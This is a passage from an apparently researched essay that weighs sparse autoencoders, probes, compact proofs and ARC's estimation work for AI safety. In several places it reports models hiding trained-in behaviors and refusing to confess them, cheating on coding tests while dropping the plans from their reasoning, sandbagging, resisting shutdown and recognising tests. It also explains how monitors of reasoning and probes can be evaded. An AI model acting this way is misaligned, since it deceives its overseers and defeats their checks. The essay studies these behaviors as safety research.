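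An earlier study by Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why. Their own probes read only the last token of a text. When they let the autoencoder probes use the highest activity of each feature anywhere in the text, as Anthropic had, these probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of the datasets they tried, up from 2.2%. But now only one side could read the whole text. The researchers therefore built a baseline that could do so too. It computes

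score = *a*₁(*x*₁·*v*) + *a*₂(*x*₂·*v*) + … + *a*ₙ(*x*ₙ·*v*)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations at each token and *v* is the direction that the probe looks for. The weights *a* add up to 1, and the probe learns to make them larger at the tokens that matter. With this baseline available, the autoencoders' share of wins dropped to 8.7%.

In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results had "initially tricked" them several times, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a better baseline. In one case, an autoencoder feature that responded to bad grammar often conflicted with the labels in a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A panel of three language models judged about a quarter of the labels to be wrong. The feature did better than the linear probe on the mislabeled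 sentences, but the probe had also flagged many of them, so a researcher without an autoencoder could have discovered the problem.

### Steering toward a topic

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested control as well as detection. Christopher Potts, who later defended the field's practical record, was one of the authors. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. A method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request, and a language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (*c*), following the request (*r*), and fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean

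3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*)

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence and ignores the request therefore scores nothing. The table gives average steering scores, together with AUROC for detecting the same concepts in text.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
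| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

An answer with no zero on any of the three counts scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six of the autoencoder's answers got a zero on at least one count. Prompting also gained the most from a better model, rising from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to nearly 1.1 on the larger, while the autoencoder's scores hardly changed.

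Some interpretability methods were competitive with the baselines. Simple methods that read activations were slightly better than prompting at detection, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed themselves, came close to fine-tuning at steering. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection. It could exploit patterns in the text, which a language model had written for the benchmark. Much of the detection task therefore seems to have been solvable by a shallow method, so a high score is weak evidence that a method had found the concept as the model represents it.

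The comparison may also have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The supervised methods were trained on 144 examples of each concept, while the autoencoders relied on labels that another language model had written for their features. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that these labels tended to describe single words and miss broader ideas, and that bad labels explained part of the poor result. When they used the labeled examples to pick a better feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

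Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with a certain tag and inactive in others. After filtering out weak candidates, they steered the larger Gemma model with the features that fitted their tags best. These features scored far above those in *AxBench* and, on several forums, roughly matched its figure for LoRA, though prompting was still ahead.

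The match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts. Prompting also improved on the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have done the same if Jørgensen and Hansen had run it on them. Their stronger result is that the autoencoder nearly caught up with prompting on the points for including the concept. The features did produce the topics on their new labels, so some of what looked like a bad dictionary in 2025 was bad labeling. Jørgensen and Hansen still doubt that steering with features suits finished products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means.

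### Finding what a model hides

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat at steering because developers train models to follow prompts. It is less reliable for finding out what a model conceals, since the model may not answer truthfully. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate their model with the hidden goal. Three teams found the goal, and the team that failed could only converse with the model.

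People often cite the game as evidence for sparse autoencoders, which the successful teams used among other methods. But these teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, and Google DeepMind noted that some of their solutions came close to searching that data. The result shows that auditors with full access can succeed, but not how much of their success came from looking inside the model.

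The experiment was also small, with four teams and one model, and nobody could play again after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Some models learned the behavior from sample conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behavior, using either a milder method or a tougher one that also penalized confessions directly.

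The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. In each condition it received one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools worked without access to the model's internals. One made the model continue plain text outside the chat format, another made it write the user's next message, and the third used prefilling. In each case, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results. Success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively. The techniques were simple in principle, but they relied on this extra engineering. Without the helper, they were no better than chatting, because the agent used them rarely or badly. It never tried plain-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

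Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Adding a steering vector for honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

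The autoencoder could still help in individual cases. By chatting with one model, the agent discovered its opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. Guided by features about regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. However, it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with two of the tools that used a helper model. In another case, the autoencoder found a feature for the format of programming-contest problems, which was closely related to the model's habit of cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence, so the scores depend on the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as on the tools.

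### Weak methods or unsuitable tasks

These results may mean either that sparse autoencoders are bad at finding the concepts a model uses, or that the tests used tasks where knowledge of a model's internals could hardly help.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides direct evidence that the autoencoders are flawed. It tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, and three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. The losses on unfamiliar prompts and the feature that responded to "living room" only in English suggest similar failings in real models.

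Marks argued for the other reading in a March 2025 exchange with the DeepMind team, where he said he doubted that even a perfect autoencoder would beat ordinary probes. He thought the harmful-requests experiment had tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis might have been true, but it is not about autoencoders, and he saw little reason to expect it to hold.

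Nanda answered that more than one experiment had led his team to change direction. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, autoencoders had shown many technical problems, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovery. He argued that uses should be easier to find if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped. He also thought that detecting harmful intent mattered in its own right. A narrow defeat would not have troubled him, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. He agreed that the tasks could be much better chosen and asked for suggestions.

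Smith and colleagues were less certain in their own write-up, saying that they had found it unexpectedly hard to know what to conclude from success or failure on a task. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case no autoencoder could express it with a few features. The necessary features might also exist in the model but be missing from the dictionary. Or the dictionary might represent misleading patterns just as well as the real one, so that nothing would lead a sparse probe to select the right features. They suspected a mixture of these and said they were confused about whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat the baselines.

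A reader of the exchange suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse. A linear probe learns directly from human labels, so it is nearly ideal for finding whatever the labels mean. The model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, and an autoencoder that correctly found the model's concept would then score lower. Karvonen and colleagues later had a predictor forecast a model's behavior after changes to the prompt, and their sparse autoencoder did not improve the forecasts. *AuditBench* also avoids the labeling problem, because a hidden behavior is a fact about the model. Autoencoders did poorly there too, which makes it harder to blame their whole record on unsuitable tasks.

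The complaint about tasks also protects interpretability less than it may seem to. Marks distinguishes two lessons from a strong baseline. The first is that the original success was less impressive than people thought. The second is that problems where interpretability can win are rarer than people thought, which counts against the whole field and not only autoencoders. He draws mainly the second lesson from the search of training data in his own game. He also counts a linear probe as a rival to interpretability when people use it only to classify and learn nothing from the direction it finds. Someone who counts probes as interpretability will see the same scores as a success for simple interpretability methods over complicated ones.

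Marks nevertheless thinks that suitable problems exist. He attributes perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering dangers that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to supervising a model's thinking when no data can isolate the part that matters. For example, a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what the questioner believes may give identical answers on every question people can check, so a probe trained on those answers could not distinguish them. Another participant doubted that this would happen often, because people could put so much effort into creating better data instead.

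In the same exchange, Marks wrote that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He is an unusual defender because he does not ask critics to wait for better tools. Results like those in *AuditBench* should therefore count for more with him than with someone who expects benefits only after near-complete understanding.

### Whether the simple methods keep working

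A member of the DeepMind team wrote in the March 2025 discussion that people can currently explain much of what models do without looking inside them. He said he was continuing with interpretability because this may not last. The second reply depends on the same expectation, because a shallow method does little harm if it keeps working.

*AuditBench* gives some idea of how these tools fare as models get better at hiding things. On models that had learned from sample conversations and received the tougher training against confessing, the best tool beat ordinary chatting by only 2.1 percentage points, and most tools did worse. The large gains from plain-text completion came mainly from models that had learned from documents. Those models had seen their hidden behavior described in plain text, so asking for more plain text brought it out. Like the cue in a shallow lie detector, this method may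 not carry over to a dangerous future model, since nobody knows whether such a model would have learned its behavior in a similar way.

The simple tools therefore lost their lead on the hardest models, but tools for reading activations did not replace them as the best option. With the tougher training, the activation tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on average. Someone who prefers deeper methods can take the simple tools' decline as support but has to explain why reading activations reduced success. Some other results are more encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a study in which investigators without access to the internals could not identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. In another study, an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the topic of the training better than agents that relied on prompts.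 However, narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so this result may not carry over to ordinary models.

Simple steering vectors have also had mixed results. One did best in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda uses as an example to argue for trying easy methods first, but the honesty vector in *AuditBench* misled the investigator. In either case, a vector is easy to make, and most of the work is in finding out what it does.

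Of the simple methods, reading a model's written reasoning has the most obvious weakness, because a model may not write down what influences it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That year, OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing down its plans to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing down the plans but kept cheating.

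A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. In the study of Gemini's resistance to shutdown, the researchers used it only to form a hypothesis, which they then tested by rewriting the prompt. If future models write less informative reasoning, investigators will lose an easy source of hypotheses, but they will still be able to test hypotheses by changing the prompt. A monitor that checks a deployed model's reasoning for bad intentions is more vulnerable to this loss, because it often has no second chance to check.

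### Activations turned into sentences

If a model's written reasoning becomes less useful, a translation of its activations into text might replace it. Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder describes activations in sentences, rather than as a sparse autoencoder's list of features. This avoids the labeling problem that hurt the autoencoders in *AxBench*, since nobody has to work out what each feature means. But the translator is a language model, so it may add plausible details that aren't in the activations.

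*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* gives the example of a translation that describes the model as thinking about being evaluated when the activation contains no such thought. The essay concludes that the tool may fail at safety as well as at understanding, since it could invent the thoughts a monitor is supposed to detect. The practical importance of this problem depends on how often it happens, but the essay doesn't give a rate, and Anthropic had warned only that it could happen "in principle".

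The invented sentence would be hard to detect by reading it. If a language model knows it is translating the activations of another model midway through a suspicious-looking scenario, it could guess that the other model suspects a test, and would often be right. To see whether the activations contributed anything, a researcher has to compare the translation with what a model would say from the text alone. The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues comes close to this comparison, and the translations in it gave the predictors no overall advantage.

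Activation oracles can also invent things, but their results show more clearly where such tools could be useful. In *AuditBench* they were among the two strongest tools for working with internals, and helped with 8 of the 14 hidden behaviors. The agent could check each suggestion by talking to the model, so it might lose time on a false one but did not have to accept it as its answer. The false confessions from honesty steering show that false leads can waste a lot of time. An investigator with time to test each lead can tolerate a tool that sometimes invents things, as long as it also provides leads that the transcript does not.

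## The reply that only full reverse engineering can give strong guarantees

The third reply to the critics is that only full reverse engineering can give a strong guarantee, one that holds even for untested inputs. Someone deciding whether to release a very powerful model may want such a guarantee rather than just good leads, because a single failure in an unforeseen situation could be catastrophic.

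The reply combines two claims, that nothing weaker than full reverse engineering gives a strong guarantee and that people can achieve full reverse engineering. Either could be true without the other. If only the first is true, nobody will get a strong guarantee, and people have to plan for safety without one. If only the second is true, something weaker would also give a strong guarantee, so full reverse engineering is one option among several, and people can compare the resources each requires.

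### What testing can establish

Suppose testers draw 10,000 prompts at random from a large collection, run a model on each, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A model that answers ten million such prompts a day could stay within that bound and still fail 3,000 times a day. The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials, so pushing it below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

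The bound also applies only to the set of inputs that the testers drew from. If the model recognizes tests, the bound doesn't cover situations that don't look like tests, however many trials the testers run. If the 100 honeypots that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed were independent draws from a larger set, its failure rate on that set would be below about 3%. The 8% or 9% failure rate that Anthropic saw after steering is consistent with this, because the 3% bound describes the unaltered model in situations that it could recognize as tests.

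Testers could sample from real use instead, where there is no test to recognize. This helps with common failures, but it would reveal a catastrophe only after it had happened. If a model misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity, the sample might also never include that behavior.

So the reply is right about testing, but testing isn't the only alternative to full reverse engineering. Software that blocks every payment above $100 limits what a model can spend, regardless of what the model computes or what input it receives. Such restrictions limit the model's effects rather than its outputs, and they work only for dangers that people can specify in advance and block physically or digitally. They help little with a model that gives advice or writes code for people to run elsewhere.

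### Gao's case for understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, makes a more modest case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants to understand networks fully but concedes that this might be impossible. Gao's two reasons for trying don't depend on a guarantee.

One argument for this reply is an analogy with debugging. Programmers often look for a bug by adding lines that print a few values while the program runs. Each run reveals only a little, and the resulting picture can be misleading. When they switch to a debugger, which lets them pause the program and inspect its state, they may discover all at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when behavior can't distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming. The analogy is a good argument for looking inside models,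 but it supports partial understanding about as well as full understanding, because programmers use debuggers on programs they only partly understand, and a debugger can't show that no bugs remain.

The other reason is that future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. Gao compares many safety methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works again. People who do this don't know when the fix will fail. If they know why a method works, they can better predict which changes would break it, and may get some warning. This is a stronger argument for depth, but it depends on the explanation carrying over to new systems. Even a complete account of one network's circuits could be of little help in understanding a successor with a different design.

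A commenter on Gao's post added that many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behavior and then use it to improve the model. A developer might train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, but this also rewards the model for deceiving in ways the probe can't detect. Choosing among finished models by their probe scores creates the same pressure more slowly. The commenter therefore thinks there is a limit to how well such methods can work, and that deeper understanding would raise it. Researchers could find and fix the underlying cause of bad behavior, and the signals might be harder to evade. The last point is a conjecture, since nobody has compared signals from fully understood models with signals from ordinary models.

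A proven bound would stay reliable under this pressure. If a valid proof shows that a model's accuracy is at least *b*, and developers train the model to raise *b*, its accuracy will be at least the new *b*. Training a model to raise a probe's honesty score does not similarly guarantee that the model becomes more honest.

### A proof based on a model's mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs of this kind. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and about 8,000 weights, and their average accuracy across all possible inputs was 99.92%.

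The researchers first worked out how the networks found the largest number. A component called an attention head sets how much weight to give each number in the sequence and then copies what it attends to. These heads gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. This factor compounds, so a 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as a 40, and the head outputs 50. Close numbers are harder to separate, and in the sequence 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 gets only a little over half of the attention.

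A proof then has two parts. One is a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a number *b*. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights in a network of this design, *b* cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Researchers need to make the argument only once, and for each new network of the same design they just repeat the calculation. This is a limited version of the transfer that Gao hopes for.

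The simplest calculation runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the input. Sequences of ten numbers would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

Knowing the mechanism reduces the number of cases a proof must check. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design is right on certain simplified sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences related to them. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64, and only modestly with the length of the sequence. Shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends mostly on the size of a number. They group sufficiently small numbers together, assume that the most harmful member of the group is present, and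 count the sequence as a failure if the network might then get it wrong.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the operation counts rounded.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only simplified sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding terms | 34.9% | 2 million |
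| Also approximate the weight matrices | 61.0% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder bounds on the approximation errors | 0.0003% | 4 million |

Checking only the simplified sequences cut the work by a factor of about four million and weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next reduction in work was much smaller and weakened the guarantee by 25 points. Approximating the matrices saved almost no work at this network size, although it should save more in larger networks.

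The two figures for grouped numbers show how knowing a mechanism can improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two terms that both depend on *y*. When *y* is 1, the first term is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. When *y* is 2, the first is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The sum is never below 9. A quick proof that takes the minimum of each term separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1, because it combines values that can't occur together. If the researchers know that the second term depends mainly on *y*, they can move its average for each *y* into the first term, which then equals 10 in both cases. What remains of the second term is never below −1, so the quick proof now gets the correct bound, 10 + (−1) = 9. This trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

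Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the free numbers needed to describe the network's behavior under the proof's assumptions. The proof that ran the network on every sequence left about a billion, and the shorter proofs left between 4,000 and 16,000. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, which makes the method useful for grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can test an explanation obtained by any other method, and that it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

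### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was the part of each network that looked like noise. An ordinary ablation might set the unexplained parts to their average activity, but a proof has to assume that they take the worst possible values. A hundred unrelated errors of plus or minus 1 usually add up to about 10 because most of them cancel, but a proof must allow for a total of 100 unless someone can prove that they cancel.

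In these networks, the attention pattern was the product of several matrices. Approximating that product directly caused only a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will get worse in large language models, which have many more layers in which errors could combine.

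They avoided the problem where they could by doing more arithmetic. For example, they didn't fully understand how the head copied a number, so they multiplied out the relevant matrices and checked the result. The successful proofs therefore combined partial understanding with brute-force calculation and still covered every possible input.

### Explanations that people need not read

ARC, the nonprofit whose research plan Vaintrob criticized, funded the work on compact proofs and has since pursued a different kind of explanation. It wants an algorithm that reads a network's weights and estimates how often the network will do something, such as cause a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that sounds an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the network's structure shows that they are independent, so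 the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas waiting for the alarm itself would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC presumes that unexplained parts are unrelated unless the explanation gives a reason to think they are related, instead of assuming the worst case. For the hundred small errors, this gives a total error of 10 instead of 100. The result is an estimate, not a proven bound, because the presumption can be wrong.

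ARC calls such an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles the behavior already seen. Suppose a rough analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A tester would estimate the average at 1. ARC's estimator would count those hundred outputs as 1 but still predict 0 for all other inputs until it had an explanation for the 1s. This suspicion is appropriate for a model that may behave well only on the inputs people test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

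To measure progress, ARC compares its estimates with sampling. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that allows an estimator to achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

in about the time that it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the accuracy that a tester would expect from 1/ε² random samples. As stated, an explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network. It expects an estimator that can match sampling in every case to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

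These explanations could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. ARC says it wants an algorithm to understand the network fully, while most interpretability researchers want people to understand it partially. The estimator also might not be able to check that the explanation is true. To address this, ARC proposes that a second algorithm build the explanation during training, using about as much computing power as the training itself, and that the whole procedure be accurate on average over training runs.

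In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher gives a reason to watch a network's training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody who reads the result can efficiently learn more than its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, reading them after training would be hopeless. A commenter on Gao's post also worried that an AI might encrypt its thoughts. There is no evidence that ordinary training produces such networks, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that reverse engineering a finished model will always work.

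### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, a month after Gao's post, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks, as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand large ones. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC had studied three of them closely, each of which takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

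The smallest network has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. It divides the plane of possible inputs into regions, and its output follows a linear formula within each one. ARC checked every region and found that the network is always right in some, and in the others is wrong only in a thin sliver where the two numbers are almost equal. ARC used the width of the sliver to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Getting the same precision by testing random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

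ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete by measuring, in bits, how surprising the facts it relies on are. A yes-or-no check that could easily have gone the other way counts as one bit. The explanation of the smallest network used 18 such checks and two near-coincidences between coefficients, which together added about 22 bits, for a total of about 40. ARC considers an explanation complete if the total, including any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy, is no larger than the amount of selection that training put into the weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

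A mathematician who commented on Gao's post had asked whether researchers might explain a model separately on many small regions of its inputs without finding a single explanation for all of them. ARC explained the smallest network in much this way. The approach doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a network with 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy, which it considers more or less understood.

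ARC did not succeed with the next network, which has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. It did learn a good deal about how the network works. Two neurons keep track of the largest number so far, and others compute what the maximum would be if one number were left out. That is a sensible way to find the second largest, since leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it needed 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16.

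By the standards of many interpretability papers, this is a success. But most of the other neurons have dense connections that ARC could not match to its hand-built version, and ARC couldn't explain how the approximation errors combine. It couldn't calculate the trained network's accuracy from the weights, at least not as efficiently as by testing the network on random inputs. Readers who took up the challenge have since described more of the network, including how it represents the time since the largest number appeared. ARC asked one of them whether the description could be used to estimate accuracy, which would require deducing from the weights certain correlations that the reader had only observed.

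The AlgZoo result is strong evidence that full reverse engineering is a long way off. ARC says that understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for understanding a language model, which can easily perform the same tasks. A defender could answer that ARC's standard is stricter than most purposes require, which is fair for debugging. But someone who wants a guarantee about how often a model fails needs something very like the number ARC couldn't calculate.

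### Progress on untrained networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported an algorithm for simple layered networks with random weights. The algorithm starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were more accurate than sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases used less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same accuracy.

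The advantage was larger for rare events. Testers who draw *N* samples learn almost nothing about events much rarer than 1 in *N*. With similar computation, ARC's algorithm was sometimes accurate to within 30% on probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in *N*. A guarantee against catastrophe requires this sort of ability, and the result is the best evidence so far that reading weights can reveal something that testing can't.

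The algorithm performs worse as networks get deeper. In May, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to improve on it using any method, including sampling. The first phase used 32-layer networks. In August, the entrant jamesrahenry reported in *predicting a network without running* that well-designed sampling did better in that phase than pure calculation from the weights. One team worked out that even a perfect version of the standard calculation would have placed only about fifth. Many strong entries combined the two approaches, for example by using quick checks to find neurons that would always or never be active and then sampling only the uncertain ones. But the entrants were estimating average outputs, where sampling is strongest, so their scores provide little evidence about rare events.

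Trained networks remain the main problem, because ARC's algorithm relies on the weights being random and would miss the structure that training introduces. ARC hopes to track this structure by updating an explanation at each step of training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure and has no clear definition of "mechanistic". It adds that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

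### Too much detail for one person

Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, a commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter argued that answering a question about the model perfectly would require dealing with all of that detail, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model might invalidate the answer and would have to be ruled out. On this view, it would not be enough to take a long time over each question and look up only the relevant parts, as a defender might suggest.

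A defender might then settle for answers that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than those from shallow methods. The commenter thinks this is also hard in practice, partly because networks can compensate when researchers disable a component, and asks why anyone would still call such work ambitious. The commenter likes most of the research called ambitious and wants it to continue, but objects to promising something that is probably impossible.

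The objection is much weaker if many people, or a computer, can check the parts separately. Gross and colleagues didn't have to keep millions of operations in mind, because they only needed to trust the argument and the program that did the arithmetic. But someone would still have to derive a claim about the whole from the checked parts, which is difficult because errors compound.

### What an incomplete explanation can hide

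An explanation that covers most of a model may leave out the dangerous part. A common way to score an explanation is to replace part of the model with what the explanation predicts and measure how much of the model's performance remains, compared with replacing that part by its average activity. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue among researchers, one participant pointed out that by this measure the early model GPT-2 is already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation that recovered 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only abilities that were never dangerous. By the participant's rough figures, recovering anything less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

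Another participant doubted that useful explanations had to reach 99%. Much of the important difference between two models might lie in a few places, which researchers could study directly. Some of the apparent gap might also come from researchers' crude methods of replacing components. But the participant agreed that proving a model safe by listing all its features would require something like 99.9%.

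Even a nearly complete explanation of a model might not give a strong guarantee. Suppose a particular phrase, found in one input in a million, makes the model behave badly. Removing that behavior would barely change the model's average performance, so an explanation could account for 99.999% of performance and miss it entirely. Such a percentage guarantees nothing unless researchers can also bound what the unexplained parts can do. Compact proofs supply this bound by assuming the worst about those parts, which lets their guarantees cover the parts but also makes the guarantees weak.

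Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but can still add a layer of evidence to others. Suppose that behavioral tests miss 10% of deceptive models and a tool that reads activations misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, the two together miss only 3%. But if models that fool the tests can usually fool the tool too, the two together could miss as many as 10%, in which case the tool adds nothing. By Nanda's argument, then, tools are more useful if they fail for different reasons than the tests do, even if both are unreliable. On this view, interpretability can be valuable without giving a guarantee, and before full reverse engineering is achieved.

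### Whether anything else could give a guarantee

Taken literally, the claim that only full reverse engineering gives a strong guarantee is false for very small networks. Gross and colleagues got their best guarantee by running the network on every input, which required no understanding of it, and got useful ones by combining partial understanding with extra computation. A defender can fairly reply that nobody could run a language model on every possible input, because there are far too many. The more plausible claim is that for large networks, a guarantee is computationally feasible only with some detailed account of the mechanism. Nothing in the work of Gross and colleagues or ARC contradicts this claim, and much of it suggests the claim is true.

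ARC's program challenges a different part of the claim. Full reverse engineering, as its defenders use the term, produces an explanation that people can check. If ARC succeeds, people could reliably estimate a model's failure rate from explanations that no one can read. So far this is only a possible counterexample, because ARC has no such estimates for trained networks beyond the very smallest. The guarantee would also be somewhat weaker than a proven bound, because an estimate that presumes independence can be too low. ARC eventually wants to train models to reduce their estimated chance of catastrophe, which would favor any model whose estimate was wrongly low.

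All of these routes also need an exact statement of what the guarantee covers. This was easy for Gross and colleagues, whose model only had to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of deception or catastrophe. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC suggests building the catastrophe detector out of existing language models and acknowledges that a smarter model might fool it. A correct estimate would then describe how often the detector flags a catastrophe, which may differ from how often one happens. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

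## How much of a neural network has been reverse-engineered

A strong guarantee would need a nearly complete explanation of a model, or at least a bound on what the explanation leaves out. How close researchers are to that depends on how they measure completeness. An explanation can score 90% on a lenient measure while missing much of what the model does, and no current method scores above zero on the strictest measures.

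### Loss recovered

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the unit is the nat. To score an explanation by substituting it for part of the model, researchers calculate

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation substituted) / (ablated loss − original loss)

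The ablated loss is the model's loss after researchers remove the part being explained or freeze it at its average. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does no better than ablation scores 0.

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats, ablation raises it to 7.0, and substituting the explanation gives 3.4. The explanation then recovers (7.0 − 3.4) / (7.0 − 3.0), or 90%, of the loss. It looks worse when measured by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain, and here it rises from about 20 with the original model to about 30 with the explanation, a factor of about 1.5.

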